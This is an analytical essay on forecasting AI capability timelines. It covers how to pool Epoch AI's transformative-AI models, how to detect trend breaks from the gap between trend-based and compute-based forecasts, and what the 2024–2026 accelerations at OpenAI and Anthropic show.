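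Eight Epoch AI staff members set the weights. Each estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Epoch AI rescaled each person's answers to add up to one, then averaged them across the staff. The staff disagreed widely, with weights on biological anchors ranging from 0.14 to 0.83.

Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool because each starts from different assumptions, so a model's weight can represent the probability that its assumptions are right. It combined the judgement-based forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, because each already accounts for many considerations, and got a median of 2045. The reasoning about models is only partly convincing because it requires exactly one model to be right, but their assumptions are not mutually exclusive, and biological anchors and semi-informative priors both use data on compute.

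The review says that the pooled dates are sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". The rounded numbers in the table support this only in part. For 2050, the pooled probability is about 29% with the linear pool and 24% with the geometric mean of odds, a difference of five points. When individual staff members' weights replace the average, the linear pool's result ranges from 16% to 41%. For 2100, both methods give 51%.

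The warning is more convincing for quantile averaging, which would put the pooled median at about 2102 at the earliest. It could be much later, because every extra thousand years in the research-insights median adds 30 years to the pooled median.

The 29% also differs from the published 27% because Epoch AI first fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each model's few known probabilities and then pooled the curves. The effect is clearer for 2030, where the table's inputs average 6% but the published pool gives 8%, equal to the highest input. Rounding can't explain that gap, so some fitted curves must differ noticeably from the original forecasts.

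### Different milestones

Epoch AI notes that the review's forecasts also refer to different events. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, predicted when an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test. The growth model predicts a new mode of economic growth, which needn't come from AI. Transformative AI could arrive long before anyone emulates a brain.

Pooling forecasts of different milestones treats a difference in definition as uncertainty. If two forecasters agree on everything but forecast different milestones, which both expect to be four years apart, an equally weighted linear pool adds 4²/4 = 4 square years to the average of their variances.

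Both forecasts should be converted to the same milestone before they are pooled. For example, on Kwa and colleagues' figures, reaching a one-month horizon at 80% success takes 2 to 2.6 more doublings than reaching it at 50%. If the doubling time is four months, the 80% milestone comes eight to ten months later. That delay is also uncertain, so the converted distribution should be wider than the original.

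### When a model allows for "never"

Some models leave a chance that the milestone never arrives. A compute chain can do this if growth in compute and algorithms stops before capability reaches the required level. The mean date is then infinite, and the variance formula no longer applies. The pooling rules also disagree about how likely the milestone is to happen at all. Suppose one model gives it a 99.9% chance of ever happening and another gives it 60%. With equal weights, the pooled chance is

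- 80% with the linear pool.
- 97% with the geometric mean of odds, because the first model has odds of 999 to 1.
- 60% with quantile averaging, because any percentile above 60 has no date in the second model.

The linear pool is the easiest to defend here because only one model can be right about whether the milestone is possible.

A median can also leave out this probability. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the milestone ever arrives and, if it does, a normal distribution centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 5 years. The median if it arrives is 2040, but the overall probability doesn't reach 50% until late 2044. Pooling one model's conditional dates with another's overall dates would make the result too early.

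"Never" is also different from "not before the model stops". The shorter-range weather forecast in Cunen and colleagues' study covered only 46 days. When a simulated autumn had no freeze by then, they recorded the date as later than day 46 but unknown. Forecasters should do the same when an AI simulation ends in 2050 without reaching the capability. Epoch AI instead fitted gamma distributions, which always reach 100% eventually. A model that gives 20% by 2100 therefore puts the other 80% on later dates, which is why the pooled 90th percentile is the year 3022.

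### What has happened to these forecasts since

Nobody can yet score the medians in the review, since even the earliest, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, was 2039. But several forecasters have moved to earlier dates. Cotra's personal median was already 2040 when the review appeared, 12 years earlier than her original model's median. Samotsvety moved its forecast earlier soon after the review's first version, and Epoch AI attributed much of the change to a shift away from models based on historical base rates. By July 2026, Metaculus's median for the first general AI system had moved to October 2032.

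These changes have moved current opinion further from the pooled median of 2089, but they don't prove that it was wrong. If the newer forecasts are better informed, the changes also suggest that the late models shifted the median in the wrong direction.

Time alone will do little to show which model was right. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, each model's weight should be multiplied by the probability it gave to that outcome, then rescaled so the weights sum to one. Biological anchors gave 92% and semi-informative priors 94%, so the weight on biological anchors would fall only from 0.50 to 0.49. Measured progress in capability is much more informative, but a model based on counting failed attempts can't use it.

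## What a gap between the forecasts says about a change in trend

Combining a direct trend forecast and a compute-based forecast into one distribution discards the gap between them. The gap is worth keeping because it shows some changes in trend before the target date. Other changes appear only once the outcome is known, in how far and in which direction each forecast missed.

### What cancels out of the gap

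The gap here is the chain's forecast minus the direct trend's, both as base-2 logarithms. Each forecast equals the outcome minus its own error, so the outcome drops out:

gap = (error of the direct trend) − (error of the chain)

In the earlier error model, both forecasts miss the algorithmic surprise *a* and the unforeseen change in compute growth *q*. Only the trend misses the foreseen change *p*, and only the chain has the parameter error *u*. Substituting gives

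gap = (*a* + *p* + *q*) − (*a* + *q* + *u*) = *p* − *u*

The algorithmic surprise cancels, however large it is. Suppose both forecasts give 16 hours, and a new training method then lifts the frontier to 64 hours. The gap was zero all along, yet both forecasts are two doublings too low. A new set of test tasks that doubled every reading would also leave the gap at zero. (When the chain expects a large slowdown, the two forecasts take on shared errors unequally, so the cancellation is only approximate.)

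The difference between the two forecasts' errors equals the gap between the forecasts, which the forecaster already knew. The outcome therefore adds one new fact, its position relative to the two forecasts.

### Four diagnoses

Crossing the size of the gap with the position of the outcome gives four cases.

| Case | Gap beforehand | Outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Narrow | Near both forecasts | Inputs grew as before and still had the same effect |
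| Both wrong together | Narrow | Far from both | Algorithms or measurement changed, or compute changed in a way the chain missed |
| Only the chain right | Wide | Near the chain | Compute growth changed as planned |
| Only the trend right | Wide | Near the trend | The chain's parameters failed, or the planned change in compute never happened |

Causes can also offset each other. In the earlier example, the trend gave 16 hours after two years, and the chain gave 4 because it used a forecast that compute growth would halve. If the outcome is 16 hours, compute growth may not have slowed, or it may have slowed while AI systems improved the algorithms fast enough to make up the difference.

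The forecaster can tell these apart by rerunning the chain with the compute that developers actually used, though outsiders rarely have those figures. If the rerun gives 16 hours, the chain's parameters were fine and only its compute forecast was wrong. If it still gives 4 hours, the error is in the parameters or in the assumption about algorithms.

### How wide a gap is unusual

A gap of one doubling may be unusual for a three-month forecast but ordinary for a five-year one, so the forecaster should divide the gap by the standard deviation of gaps at the same forecast range.

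Suppose the horizon has been doubling every seven months, or 1.71 times a year, and compute growth halves. If horizon growth halves with it, the gap between the forecasts widens by 0.86 doublings a year. If the gap's usual spread is one doubling, the gap takes 2.3 years to reach two spreads, a common threshold for a signal. If the horizon had instead been doubling every 3.6 months, the gap would widen by 1.67 doublings a year and reach that threshold in 1.2 years.

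If the chain includes future spending plans, the forecaster can see the full gap today by forecasting for a date 2.3 years after the slowdown begins. If the chain uses only compute that developers have already installed, the forecaster has to wait until that date to see the full gap.

Looking further ahead doesn't always help, because the usual spread also grows with the range. Suppose uncertainty about the chain's parameters normally makes the two growth rates differ by half a doubling a year. A gap that widens by 0.86 doublings a year is then 1.7 times the usual spread at every range, so it never reaches twice the spread.

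Past gaps also give a poor estimate of how much the two forecasts usually differ. The forecasts stayed close while compute grew steadily, so almost any new gap would look extraordinary by comparison. A better estimate comes from running the compute-based forecast many times with different plausible parameter values and measuring how much the results vary.

### Adding up small misses

A two-spread rule looks at one reading at a time and ignores a run of moderate misses in the same direction. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, adds them up. To watch for a slowdown, let *z*ₜ be the amount by which the outcome falls short of the trend's forecast in period *t*, in units of its usual standard deviation. The running total is

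*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

The allowance *k*, often one half, stops ordinary noise from building up. When the total exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The table applies this to trend forecasts made one quarter ahead, assuming independent forecast errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. Halving the horizon's growth rate lowers each quarter's outcome by 0.21 doublings if the horizon had been doubling every seven months, and by 0.42 if every 3.6 months. The delays are averages calculated with a standard approximation.

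| Alarm threshold | One false alarm about every | Delay at seven-month doubling | Delay at 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |
| 4 | 85 years | 3.6 years | 1.3 years |

A forecaster who can tolerate one false alarm a decade would detect the slowdown about two years sooner at the slower doubling time. Real delays would probably be longer, because an error of 0.3 doublings is small compared with METR's historical error bars, which are about a factor of two in each direction.

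The CUSUM works better on misses than on gaps, because a wrong elasticity in the chain pushes every gap in the same direction. A running total of gaps would then eventually raise an alarm even if the trend hadn't changed.

Giacomini and Rossi's *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (2009) offers a formal test. For each new forecast, they calculate the *surprise loss*, which is the forecast's squared error minus the model's average squared error on the data used to fit it. A forecast has broken down if the average surprise loss is clearly above zero. They applied the test to forecasts of US inflation from unemployment and found a breakdown, which they linked to inflation volatility and changes in monetary policy.

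Suppose a trend line has an average squared error of 0.3 on its own data, and the next four squared errors are 0.2, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.9. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives surprise losses that average 0.7, with a standard error of 0.36. The ratio of the two is 1.9, which exceeds the usual large-sample threshold of 1.64 but not the threshold of about 2.35 that is more appropriate for only four errors.

The test shows that a forecast has broken down, but not why. Running it on both forecasts narrows down the cause. A change in algorithms or measurement should make both break down, while a change in compute that was already included in the compute-based forecast should affect only the direct trend forecast.

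### Disagreement and uncertainty

It is tempting to treat a wide gap as a sign of great uncertainty and a narrow one as reassurance. For any two forecasts, an exact identity connects the gap to their errors:

average of the two squared errors = (error of their average)² + (gap/2)²

When the two forecasts are two doublings apart, their squared errors must average at least 1, even if the truth lies exactly halfway between them. But both forecasts could be wrong by any amount even when they agree.

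The gap may not even predict the size of the combined forecast's error. If *p* and *u* are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, their difference is independent of their sum. The gap depends on the difference, while the error of an equally weighted average depends on the sum, so a wide gap doesn't make a large error in that average more likely.

Economists have tested whether disagreement between forecasters indicates uncertainty, using surveys that ask each forecaster for a best guess and for probabilities across a range of outcomes. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, found that disagreement between the best guesses tended to understate the uncertainty in the probabilities. Rich and Tracy (2010), using matched answers from the same forecasters, found little evidence that disagreement about inflation is a useful proxy for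 uncertainty.

*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) splits total uncertainty into disagreement among forecasters and the variance of future shocks that affect all of them. Disagreement therefore tracks uncertainty well only when these common shocks are small, as in calm periods and at short range. AI forecasts over several years are exposed to large common shocks, such as the arrival of reasoning models, so a narrow gap between a direct trend forecast and a compute-based forecast is a weak reason to publish a narrow range.

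### Correcting the forecasts after a break

Once outcomes show that both forecasts have become inaccurate, the forecaster can correct them before knowing why. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) analyses a simple way to do this by adding the latest error to the next forecast. Clements and Hendry argue that sudden shifts in level cause many of the worst failures in economic forecasting, and the correction brings the forecast back in line with outcomes after such a shift.

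Correcting a forecast by its last error adds noise. If the level has shifted by μ and ordinary errors have variance σ², the uncorrected forecast has an MSE of μ² + σ². The corrected forecast has an MSE of 2σ², because its error includes the noise from the last period as well as the next. The correction therefore lowers the MSE when the shift is larger than σ. If σ is half a doubling and the shift is one doubling, the MSE falls from 1.25 to 0.5. If the last miss was only noise, the correction raises the MSE from 0.25 to 0.5.

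If the growth rate has changed, adding the gap to the next forecast is not enough. Suppose growth rises from two to three doublings a year, so that the trend forecast is one doubling too low after a year. Adding that doubling starts the next forecast from the right level, but the forecast still assumes two doublings a year, so it is one doubling too low again a year later. Re-estimating the slope removes this error but relies on the few readings since the change.

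### The faster growth since 2024

The ECI's trend has one real break on which to test the diagnosis. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also finds a smaller, later acceleration in METR's time horizon, of 40% in October 2024.

OpenAI released GPT-5 during the faster period. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had put more effort into improving a smaller model after its initial training instead of training a larger one.

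A forecaster in April 2024 who extended the old ECI trend to GPT-5's release in August 2025 would have expected a gain of about 11 points, while the faster rate gives 20. Even if the chain had been given GPT-5's training compute in advance, it would have forecast a smaller gain than the trend did if it kept algorithmic progress at its old pace. The gap between the forecasts would have suggested slower growth, but growth at the frontier sped up. In the table's terms, both forecasts would have been wrong together, and the chain would have added an error of its own.

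Part of that error comes from using only the compute for one model's training. That figure omits the experiments and answer-time computing that also make models more capable. Whitfill and colleagues' chain uses total research and development compute, which grew steadily at OpenAI up to 2025, so its forecast would have stayed near the trend forecast and missed by about as much.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closest to a break test on AI data. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures, including a straight line, a line with one bend and several accelerating curves. It then tested how well each curve predicted scores up to six months after the data used to fit it. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and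 improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the growth rate is less certain than the acceleration. The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight, because the researchers knew from later results that reasoning models were worth separating. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reasoning models to fit.

The apparent acceleration may instead reflect the choice of tests. All three measures that showed it concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to produce working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML scores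 from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in trend. The acceleration was probably real on tasks with checkable answers, but its size on other tasks is unclear.

Weak early data could also exaggerate the break. Epoch AI treats scores from before 2023 as highly uncertain, and if the oldest models' scores are too high, growth before the break looks slower than it was.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

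METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic gives a clearer example of two forecasts that would have failed together. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI now rise by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate. A trend fitted to the earlier models would have predicted a rise of about 15 points over the past year. A compute-based forecast would have predicted much the same, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The gap between the two forecasts would have been close to zero, even though both would have been about 14 points too low.

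METR's own conclusion is less precise than the 1.9 estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. thezvi writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration.

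Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important step. METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, which could separate a real algorithmic gain from a change in the tests. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

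The tests used and the models included could explain some of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's caveats that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. An earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's technical reports was 1.7 times, and METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models. The estimate across all developers is lower, at 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

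In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart for different groups of models and found that a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted the data well. Over the coming year, growth at the full new rate would add about 29 points, and growth at 1.63 times the old rate would add about 25. After a jump with no change in slope, growth would stay at the old 15 points, but dprkay accepts that METR's data rule this out.

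The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread he added to after METR's review. He argues that the 2024 break in the industry's frontier trend came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models did not change trend until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. This similarity would be odd if AI assistance had caused Anthropic's acceleration, because OpenAI's happened before coding agents were good enough to help much. Anthropic may simply have scaled up its training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

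Both explanations put the shock in *a*, so neither the gap nor the misses can distinguish between them. But they lead to different forecasts. If the cause is a delayed gain from reasoning training, Anthropic's models would follow a steeper but straight line. If it is AI assistance, growth could keep accelerating as the models improve, and OpenAI should show a second break of its own.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites a third explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, a chain built on total research inputs would have diverged from the direct trend forecast in the right direction, even though one built on training compute did not. Their analysis does not establish how much AI itself contributed to the acceleration.

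### Benchmarks against real work

Two forecasts can agree with each other and with the measured outcome and still be wrong about what a reader wants to know. Naam criticizes horizon charts on these grounds. He estimates, from data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research, that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

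Some of this difference is expected. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A tenfold difference in speed would explain 3.3 of the five doublings between the inferred horizon and OpenAI's, leaving 1.7 unexplained. Naam also claims that the difference is growing, which is more serious because a constant difference would not harm a trend forecast much.

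The data behind that claim allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two groups, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Doublings in seven months |
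|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 1.4 |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 0.4 |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the pace in METR's chart, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Success came to depend less on task length, so agents gained much more on long tasks than on reliability. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. Still, whether real work has fallen behind the benchmark trend seems to depend heavily on the success rate used to define the horizon.

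The tasks may also have changed. Researchers who find that agents handle routine jobs well may give them harder ones, which would hold down measured success even as the agents improve. Success rates differ widely by type of work. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also updated its method between its September and November reports, so a difference between figures from the two reports could reflect the new method rather than a change in growth.

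None of this would show up in the gap between a direct trend forecast and a compute-based forecast when both predict METR's time horizon. To detect it, a forecaster has to score both forecasts against a second measure of outcomes, preferably one based on real work.

### Pretraining loss as a check on the middle of the chain

A compute chain normally goes directly from effective compute to capability. A measurement between the two can show which part of the chain has changed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published a series of such measurements for OpenAI's models.

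The measure is *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss. Before any further training on tasks or feedback, the model predicts each *token* (a word or part of one) in a text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, so lower is better. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

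In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) and a colleague at METR fitted two connected lines to the 13-model series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in effective compute would normally flatten the curve instead, because each doubling of compute usually lowers the loss by less than the one before.

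The series helps distinguish the break of 2024 from that of 2026. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Capability grew quickly over the same period, so OpenAI's gains must have come mostly after pretraining, from reasoning and reinforcement learning. This indirectly supports the judgement that GPT-5 did not rely on a larger training run. In 2026, by contrast, pretraining improved.

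The sevenfold figure overstates the change, however, because the earlier rate is so low. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone is 0.08, which is nearly all of the decline that a rate of 0.022 a year implies for 2022 to 2025. The new rate is therefore fast compared with the rate over a long period when OpenAI's pretraining made little progress.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, builds a rival explanation on this point. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, he argues, while its research continued and its supply of compute grew. Once it solved the problem, it could apply everything it had saved up within a few months. Free Press Journal reports a similar account from OpenAI, which credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

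If the stored-up gains explain the break, the steep decline should ease once OpenAI has used them. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the decline could continue or steepen. The series has only a few models since February, so it fits either explanation. A chain that used the actual pretraining compute would have captured part of the change, because some of it came from larger training runs.

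There are also reasons to doubt the measurement. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and the company acknowledges that the sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which changes the loss per token unless corrected for. That change came well before February 2026, so it can't easily explain a break that month. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, but thezvi doubts it.

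If other developers' losses also began to fall faster in early 2026, a backlog at OpenAI would be a less likely explanation. Microsoft has already measured its MAI-2 Base model's loss on OpenAI's test text, using the same tokens, and got 0.819, close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

### Changing the weights when a gap opens

A widening gap makes the choice of weights more important, but it is not evidence for either forecast. In the error model, the best weight on the compute-based forecast is the share of a typical gap that comes from real changes in compute. That share is the same whether the gap is half a doubling or three doublings. The forecaster should change the weight only after finding out what caused the gap.

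The simplest way to trace the gap to its causes is to change the chain's inputs one at a time, starting from the values that reproduce the trend. Suppose the trend gives 16 hours and the chain gives 4, a gap of two doublings. Lower chip orders account for 1.5 doublings and a revised elasticity for the other 0.5. The forecaster trusts the chip orders more than the revision, so accepts 80% of the first effect and 20% of the second. The combined forecast is then 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.3 doublings below the trend, or about 6.5 hours. Weighting the two forecasts equally would accept half of each effect and give 8 hours.

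A very wide gap is a reason to suspect an error in the chain. Even if effective compute stopped growing, the horizon would stay where it is rather than fall, so a slowdown can't produce a gap larger than all the growth the trend predicts. If the trend predicts growth from 1 hour to 16, for example, a chain that forecasts 30 minutes contains a mistake.

If both forecasts turn out to have missed by about the same amount at the target date, the forecaster should keep the weights and correct the level or slope of both forecasts. If only the trend forecast missed, the forecaster should give the chain somewhat more weight and refit the trend line to the period since compute growth changed.

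If the chain missed but the trend did not, the next step depends on the result of rerunning the chain with actual compute. If developers never made the planned cut to compute growth, the compute forecast was wrong, and future plans from the same source should get a lower probability. If they did make the cut and capability kept rising anyway, the chain needs a lower elasticity or faster algorithmic progress, and the trend should get most of the weight until that correction is made.
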